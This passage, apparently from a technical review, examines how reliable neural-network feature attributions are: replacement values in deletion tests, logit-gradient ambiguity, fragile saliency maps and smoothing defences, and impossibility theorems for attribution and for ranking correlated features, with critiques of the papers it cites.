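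It is less clear what happens in photographs. Researchers have proposed that adversarial training aligns the boundary between classes with the region of input space where real images lie. Shah and colleagues consider their BlockMNIST results consistent with this. They are more critical of an earlier experiment that seemed to support a related claim about the boundary's direction, because it used two-dimensional data and other researchers had proved that the claim fails in higher dimensions. They leave open how adversarial training reduces leakage in general.

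Adversarial training produces a different network, so it can't be used to explain an existing one. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the robust networks were also less accurate on ordinary images.

### How the replacement value affects a deletion test

Retraining is too slow for many uses, so researchers still rely on simple deletion tests. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how much the results of these tests depend on what replaces the deleted regions. They used a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Their maps came from methods that use gradients with respect to internal activations or attention weights rather than pixels, but the choice of replacement can affect the test results for any map.

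They deleted image patches in order of importance and averaged the network's confidence over the whole process. A lower score means that confidence fell faster, which suggests a more faithful map. They replaced patches with black, white or the image's darkest value, or used attention masking, which makes the transformer ignore a patch entirely:

| Method | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
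|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, no method was clearly better than a random order. The black value was far outside the range of any test scan, so the patches probably disrupted the network wherever they were placed. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.176 lower than the random order.

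In Poolpol and colleagues' table, the replacement had a large effect on how clearly the methods differed from random, but the two best methods swapped places over differences of at most 0.01, well within the margin of error. These results support a narrower claim than the study's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. The study also covered only one network, which classified 57% of 116 test scans correctly.

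The comparison depended more on whether a method explains one class or produces the same map for every class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its score rose from 0.336 to 0.475. Much of its advantage therefore came from explaining a specific class.

Srinivas and Fleuret point out that if the test measures the change in a logit, it measures how the image's implicit density changes. They recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

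### Equal scores for different explanations

Explanations can disagree and still do equally well on a deletion test. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) studied six neural networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers, one stop at a time. He explained each choice with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, then altered the highest-scoring customer's data and checked whether the network chose a different stop. With plain gradients, the choice changed in 46–52% of steps, and the averages for the three methods differed by no more than 0.02.

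Yet the methods emphasised different features. For networks with standard attention, plain gradients assigned about 60% of the score to customers' demands and the vehicle's capacity. Integrated Gradients assigned the largest share, over 40%, to delivery time windows.

Both can be true because the test adds up the scores of all of a customer's features before choosing which customer to alter. Two explanations that select the same customer therefore get the same result, even if one attributes the prediction to the customer's demand and the other to the time window. A dispatcher deciding which constraint to relax would get different advice from the two explanations, and the test can't show which is right.

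Afifi's randomisation check shows why such tests also need a control. In the attention networks, altering the top-ranked customer changed the decision in 47% of steps, but it still did so in 27% after he randomised the weights. In one of the graph-based designs, the figures were 49% and 12%. Networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on the top-ranked customer only about half the time. Many customers had similar scores, so small differences could change the order, but the disagreement still weakens the assumption that a retrained network relies on the same features.

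### Tests of interaction scores

Researchers have run fewer of these tests on interaction scores, mostly with simulated data. Integrated Hessians passed both randomisation checks. But it multiplies derivatives by the inputs, as Integrated Gradients does, so the inputs impose structure on the absolute scores that a check of signed scores alone could miss.

Janizek and colleagues also compared the scores with known interactions in two simulated data sets of five features each. In one, the label was the sum of all pairwise products, and in the other it was a sum of pairwise minimums and maximums. Integrated Hessians ranked the interactions more accurately than the other methods they tried. This comparison is more direct evidence than the randomisation checks, but it can't be made on real data sets, where the true interactions aren't known.

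The same obstacle limits their version of remove-and-retrain, which works only when the formula that generates the labels is known. For H-Sets, Mehrotra and colleagues deleted pixels, which works on real photographs but removes the pixels' separate effects along with their interactions.

Leakage can affect interaction scores too. The function max(0, x1 + x2 − 0.5) has a four-point difference of 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so x1 and x2 interact in the model. But no image in the data has a digit in both places, so this interaction never affects a real prediction. The pair's entry in the smoothed network's Hessian can still be large at inputs near the kink. Integrated Hessians with a baseline of zeros gives the pair a score of zero at (1, 0), because x2 equals its baseline value. A black baseline would not fully prevent leakage in BlockMNIST itself, because the uninformative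 block contains a pattern whose pixels differ from that baseline.

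## What gradients and attributions leave undetermined

Two classifiers can give the same probabilities for every input and still have different logit gradients. Two models can also have identical attributions even though raising a feature increases the output of one and lowers the output of the other. Computing the gradients or attributions more accurately doesn't solve either problem, because both can occur even when the calculations are exact.

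### Equal probabilities, different logits

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax by exp(g(x)), and this factor cancels:

exp(S_c + g) / Σ_k exp(S_k + g) = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Adding the same function g of the input to every logit of a softmax classifier leaves the probabilities, the predicted class and the loss unchanged, but it changes the gradient of each logit by ∇g. Since g can be any differentiable function, Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a logit's gradient can take any form without affecting how the network classifies.

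The same step can plant an interaction. Take the two-class version of the running example, where class A has the logit 2·x1 + x2·x3 and class B has the logit 3·x2, and add g = c·x1·x2 to both. At (1, 2, 3), this changes each logit's gradient by (2c, c, 0). It also adds c to the mixed derivative of x1 and x2 in each logit:

| c | Gradient of A's logit | Mixed derivative of x1 and x2 in A's logit | Gradient of A's logit minus B's | Probability of A |
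|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 3, 2) | 0 | (2, 0, 2) | 0.88 |
| −1 | (0, 2, 2) | −1 | (2, 0, 2) | 0.88 |
| 5 | (12, 8, 2) | 5 | (2, 0, 2) | 0.88 |

With c = −1, A's logit has zero slope in x1, although raising x1 still makes A more likely. With c = 5, x1 has the steepest slope and seems to interact strongly with x2. The planted interaction remains when model runs replace derivatives, because the four-point difference for moving x1 and x2 from 0 to their input values also changes, by 2c.

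Adding the same function to both logits can also hide a real interaction. For example, adding −x2·x3 leaves A with the additive logit 2·x1 and moves the interaction into B's logit, which becomes 3·x2 − x2·x3.

Differences between logits do not depend on g. A's logit minus B's is always 2·x1 + x2·x3 − 3·x2, because it equals log(p_A/p_B), which the probabilities determine. Its gradient, mixed derivatives and Integrated Gradients scores are therefore fixed as well. With many classes, the user can compare the predicted class with one rival, or subtract the average of all the logits, as Shrikumar and colleagues recommended for a different reason. In activation patching, a researcher can track the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Log-probabilities do not depend on g either, but the softmax adds curvature to them that can look like an interaction.

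Implementation invariance gives no protection here. It requires equal scores only for models with equal outputs, and these logits differ.

A trained network has one particular set of logits, and the gradients describe them correctly, so Srinivas and Fleuret go slightly too far when they conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own. But the usual classification loss doesn't change when the same function g of the input is added to every logit, so the labels do not determine the part that the logits share. That part depends on other things, such as the starting weights, and Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that it often reflects the density of the data. The ambiguity doesn't arise for a regression model or for a classifier that passes a single logit through a sigmoid.

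A related problem affects even logit differences. A small, rapid ripple in A's logit alone would hardly change the probabilities but could change the slopes considerably. Srinivas and Fleuret give a similar illustration for gradients of the loss. They also cite 2019 experiments in which Heo and colleagues altered networks to change their explanations without changing their classification performance.

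### Small changes to the input

An explanation can also change when the model and its predicted label stay the same. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for imperceptible changes to photographs that would alter the explanation as much as possible without changing the predicted label. They found such changes for saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) went further and made explanations resemble a target chosen in advance.

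The input Hessian H shows how this is possible. For a smooth model and a small step δ,

∇f(x + δ) ≈ ∇f(x) + H·δ

A small input change δ changes the output by about ∇f(x)·δ, plus a smaller term that depends on the curvature. It changes the gradient by about H·δ, where H is the Hessian. An attacker therefore looks for a δ that is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so the output hardly changes, but that makes H·δ large.

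In the running example, moving from (1, 2, 3) to (1, 3, 2) leaves the output at 8 but changes the gradient from (2, 3, 2) to (2, 2, 3), so x2 and x3 swap places in the ranking. The change in the gradient, (0, −1, 1), is exactly H·δ. If the product were 10·x2·x3, the same step would change the slopes for x2 and x3 by 10 each instead of 1. Strong interactions are thus one source of unstable gradients, and the curvature of single features, as in the rippled functions, is another.

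Gradients are especially vulnerable to imperceptible changes in images because images have so many pixels. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour photograph by 0.01 gives a step of length 3.9, which can change the gradient considerably. In a ReLU network, the gradient changes because the step crosses borders between linear regions.

An unstable map can still be accurate. At (1, 3, 2), the model is more sensitive to x3 than to x2. If a network responds differently to two photographs that look alike, a map that stayed the same would misdescribe at least one of them. Ghorbani and colleagues' results do undermine the habit of treating a map as a general account of how the network recognises such a picture. They also matter when the person who supplies the input benefits from a particular explanation.

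### Smoothing and its cost

Reducing the curvature makes explanations more stable. Dombrowski and colleagues derived an upper limit on how much an explanation can change, and the limit is proportional to the softplus parameter β. They therefore suggest computing the explanation on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU.

However, a smaller β makes the copy differ more from the network that makes the predictions. For softplus_β(x1 + x2), raising x1 by 0.1 changes the slope by at most about 0.25 when β is 10 and 0.025 when β is 1, but the largest error in the output increases from 0.07 to 0.69.

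In Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments, SmoothGrad and softplus made explanations about equally robust to manipulation. Softplus needs much less computation because SmoothGrad averages over many noisy copies of the input. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation directly, but explanations smoothed by either method were still substantially harder to manipulate than unsmoothed ones.

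Another option is to train the network differently. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) combines softplus units with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and a penalty on the size of the Hessian. All three made gradient maps steadier against random noise in the input.

Like adversarial training, penalising the Hessian during training doesn't help to explain an existing network. A penalty on the whole Hessian also penalises the mixed derivatives, and only a linear function avoids it completely. If the outcome depends on x2·x3, the penalty discourages the network from learning that interaction as well as spurious ones.

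### Equal attributions, opposite slopes

Completeness fixes the total of the scores, but not how the model behaves close to the input. Three functions of one feature, with a baseline of 0, show the difference:

| Function | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 1 | Attribution at x = 1 | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| max(x, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

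When a model has a single feature, any complete attribution method assigns that feature the whole change in output from the baseline. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the functions x and 3x − 2x² both get an attribution of 1, but raising x slightly above 1 increases the first and decreases the second. A positive score therefore does not mean that raising the feature will raise the output. Nor does a score of zero mean that the output is insensitive to the feature, since max(x, 1 − x) has a score of 0 even though it equals x for every x above 0.5.

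Integrated Hessians inherits the problem. With one feature its matrix has a single entry, which interaction completeness sets to f(1) − f(0). For x, the first-order part of the self-term is 1 and the second-order part is 0. For 3x − 2x², the two parts are

∫₀¹∫₀¹ (3 − 4αβ) dα dβ = 2 and ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ·(−4) dα dβ = −1

which again add up to 1. Reporting the parts separately would distinguish these two functions, but each part is still a weighted average along the path, so other functions with opposite slopes at the input could match in both.

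The same ambiguity affects scores for pairs of features. The functions x1·x2 and (3·x1 − 2·x1²)·x2 agree whenever each feature is 0 or 1, so at (1, 1) both have a four-point difference of 1 and a Shapley interaction index of 1. But their mixed derivatives there are 1 and −1, respectively. Raising x1 slightly from 1 therefore strengthens the effect of x2 in the first function and weakens it in the second.

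### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalized such examples. They treat interpreting an attribution as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know how a model responds when feature j moves by at most δ from its current value, with the other features fixed, and must decide between two candidate behaviours, g0 and g1. For a loan model, g0 might be an approval probability that rises with the feature, and g1 one that falls.

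The user sees only the attribution and chooses between g0 and g1, possibly with the help of a coin. Two numbers measure how good the user's rule is:

- *Specificity* is the lowest probability of correctly choosing g0, over all models that behave like g0 near the input.
- *Sensitivity* is the lowest probability of correctly choosing g1, over all models that behave like g1 near the input.

A perfect rule has specificity 1 and sensitivity 1. Someone who ignores the attribution and chooses g1 with probability τ has specificity 1 − τ and sensitivity τ, which add up to 1.

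The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues use a narrower version of linearity than Sundararajan and colleagues did. They require only that in an additive model, each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range that the user is asking about.
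2. The set of possible models is rich enough to include functions that follow g0 or g1 near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, every rule based on the attribution satisfies

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

The proof changes the model outside the interval around the input that the user is asking about. Suppose x = 1, δ = 0.2 and the baseline is 0. Between 0.8 and 1.2, one model equals x and another equals 2 − x. Below 0.8, each follows a straight line that reaches 1 at x = 0. Both models output 1 at the input and at the baseline, so both attributions are 0, although the first model rises around the input and the second falls. A rule that outputs "rising" with probability r for a score of 0 is right with probability r about the first model and 1 − r about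 the second, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The same construction gives any other score if both lines end at a different height.

For models with many features, Bilodeau and colleagues let the output depend only on the chosen feature, which by linearity gets the same score as before. These counterexamples therefore contain no interactions. If their kinks were smoothed, Integrated Hessians would give them cross-terms of zero and equal self-terms, so interaction scores can't be used to distinguish them either.

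The result matters because people do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues quote Liu and colleagues, who studied cancer trials and interpreted Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. The function max(x, 1 − x) shows why that conclusion doesn't follow.

However, specificity and sensitivity are worst-case measures. A single pair of models can bring their sum down to 1, even if attributions have the right sign for most trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a result about averages. They consider the models a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, where n is at least 2 and a comes from a standard normal distribution. They claim that if the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between 1/2 and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of models. Their proof also needs the baseline to average zero, which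 the statement leaves out. The claim can fail without that condition, since with n = 2 and the single baseline 0.8, the signs differ for only about 2% of models.

### Experiments on eight data sets

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave like the counterexamples. They used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in bacteria and shellfish age) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained the predictions for 20 test examples.

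To find the correct answers, they made 20 copies of each example and moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then asked two questions:

- *Recourse:* is the average output higher when the feature increases than when it decreases? The user answers yes if the attribution is above a threshold.
- *Spurious features:* does the output vary unusually strongly as the feature moves? The user answers yes if the absolute attribution is above a threshold.

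Testing each method at 40 thresholds showed how its specificity and sensitivity trade off. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with every feature at its minimum. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs around an input) did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

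The comparison favours local methods, because both questions concern small changes around the input. The experiments don't test how well a method explains why the output differs from the baseline, which is a different question. For images, SHAP was also approximated by masking blocks of pixels, which may have made its scores for single pixels less accurate. But plain gradients need no such approximation, and they did no better on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tables are simpler, so the slope at one point is a better guide to how the output changes over 10% of a feature's range.

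### Small steps and repeated queries

The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, because they are not complete. For any differentiable model, the gradient gives the correct rate of change for small enough steps. For example, it distinguishes x from 3x − 2x² at x = 1, where their gradients are 1 and −1.

How small the steps must be depends on the curvature. If the second derivative never exceeds M in absolute value, the gradient's prediction for a step of length h is wrong by at most M·h²/2. For 3x − 2x², M is 4. Lowering x from 1 to 0.9 raises the output by 0.08, close to the predicted 0.1. Lowering it to 0.5 leaves the output unchanged, but the gradient predicts a rise of 0.5.

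In one proposition, Bilodeau and colleagues overstate what gradients can do. They claim that a single step size exists at which gradients perfectly separate sensitive from insensitive models across a whole class. That class could include every function with a gradient at the input. But the functions 0 and K·x² both have a slope of 0 at x = 0, and for any step size, a large enough K makes K·x² change substantially within that step. The claim holds only if a single limit on curvature applies to every model in the class.

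For larger changes, the user can run the model. Suppose the output never changes by more than one unit per unit of a feature, and the user wants to know whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 ever moves the output by 0.01. If it does so at some point, the output must also differ from its original value everywhere less than 0.01 from that point. Three evenly spaced queries can put every point in the range within 0.0084 of a query, so at least one of them will return an output that differs from the original.

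Testing combinations of features takes many more queries. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a possible watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 random queries would detect this kind of sensitivity more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. The guarantee also requires a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change, which users of a large network rarely have. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even with such a limit, because the theorem's counterexamples can satisfy it too.

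### Replies and related results

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones. It calls the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues unsurprising and interprets it as showing that a linear model can't approximate a highly nonlinear one. It says its own theorems, by contrast, show that attribution fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features.

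This reply understates the theorem, which shows that attributions can fail to reveal even the direction of a small change, not just that they can fail to approximate a whole function. The counterexamples are also simple functions, such as 3x − 2x². *Sum-of-Parts* also objects that Bilodeau and colleagues offer no clear way forward, but they propose repeated queries and prove a guarantee for them.

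Sarpong and Commey's defence of baselines is a better answer to the theorem. An attribution can correctly account for the difference from a baseline, and the theorem shows only that this answer does not carry over to questions about small changes.

A later result also limits what plain gradients can explain. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much an explanation tells a user who already knows the prediction and the general class of functions that the model belongs to. They call an explanation informative if the functions in that class that match both the prediction and the explanation have lower Rademacher complexity than those that match the prediction alone. Rademacher complexity is a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is, based on how well its functions can fit random labels.

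The gradient is informative about a linear function because the output and gradient at one point determine the whole function. It is uninformative when the function could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. If one of these functions fits some labels well, we can bend it in a tiny neighbourhood of the input until it has the required gradient, without changing its values at the labelled points. The functions that have this gradient can therefore fit the labels as well as the full class can. The same argument works for functions that stay within a small distance of a straight line.

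From such explanations, the user learns the model's slope at the input but can't infer how the model behaves anywhere else. Günther and colleagues conclude that the explanations give no tangible information about complex models, which is too strong as a general statement. Their conclusion also depends on the class of functions considered, and the set of all differentiable functions is far larger than the set of networks that training is likely to produce.

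They find that gradients become informative if the model's slopes and curvature are small, so they suggest that developers either disclose limits on both or guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input. This fits the error bound M·h²/2, since a user who knows M, the limit on curvature, can work out how far from the input to trust the slope.

### Ranking correlated features

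Retraining can reverse the ranking of features without affecting predictions. If x1 and x2 are equal in all the data, the models 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2 and 0.1·x1 + 0.9·x2 make the same predictions, but ranking the features by gradient gives opposite orders for the two models.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. They define these terms as follows:

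- A *faithful* ranking places one feature above another whenever the model gives it a higher importance score.
- A *stable* ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- A *complete* ranking decides every pair, without ties. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the change in output.

The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. A complete ranking must place one above the other, and a stable ranking keeps that order for every model. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore unfaithful to one of the two models.

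The argument is valid but close to a restatement of its assumption. If two models rank x1 and x2 in opposite orders, faithfulness to one requires x1 above x2 and faithfulness to the other requires x2 above x1. Under these definitions, a faithful ranking therefore can't be stable, even if it allows ties, so the argument doesn't need completeness. Ties would resolve the conflict only if Caraker and colleagues used a weaker definition, in which a ranking is faithful as long as it never reverses a model's order.

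The more important question is how often retraining reverses a ranking. Caraker and colleagues argue that when two features are correlated, either is equally likely to rank higher. This holds if the features are interchangeable in both the data and the training procedure, but if one predicts the outcome better, most models may give the same order. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets, which suggests that the problem is common. This evidence mainly concerns SHAP rankings of gradient-boosted trees, models that add up many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Afifi's routing experiments suggest that neural networks have the same problem, since the most important customer often changed when only the network's random starting point did.

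Their quantitative predictions are less reliable. For features with a correlation of 0.9, their basic formula predicts that a boosted model will use the dominant feature 5.26 times as often as another feature in the same group. In their simulations, the ratio was 1.99 for trees with one split and 1.30 for trees of depth 3. They add a correction for this discrepancy and describe the bounds as order-of-magnitude estimates.

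*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau and colleagues, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. Caraker and colleagues, three independent researchers, released their paper as a preprint in May 2026. Its title page lists no journal or conference, so it may not have been peer reviewed. They checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. This shows that the theorems follow from their definitions and axioms, but not that the definitions suit the purpose. Caraker and colleagues also misreport the 2024 paper as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, when Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both.

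As a remedy, they propose averaging importance scores over at least 25 independently trained models and reporting a tie where the average difference is too small to be reliable. This is a sensible way to describe what models trained on the data typically learn, but it can misdescribe the model in use. If a lender uses 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2, the average over many retrained models may show a tie between x1 and x2, even though the lender's decisions depend nine times as strongly on x1.
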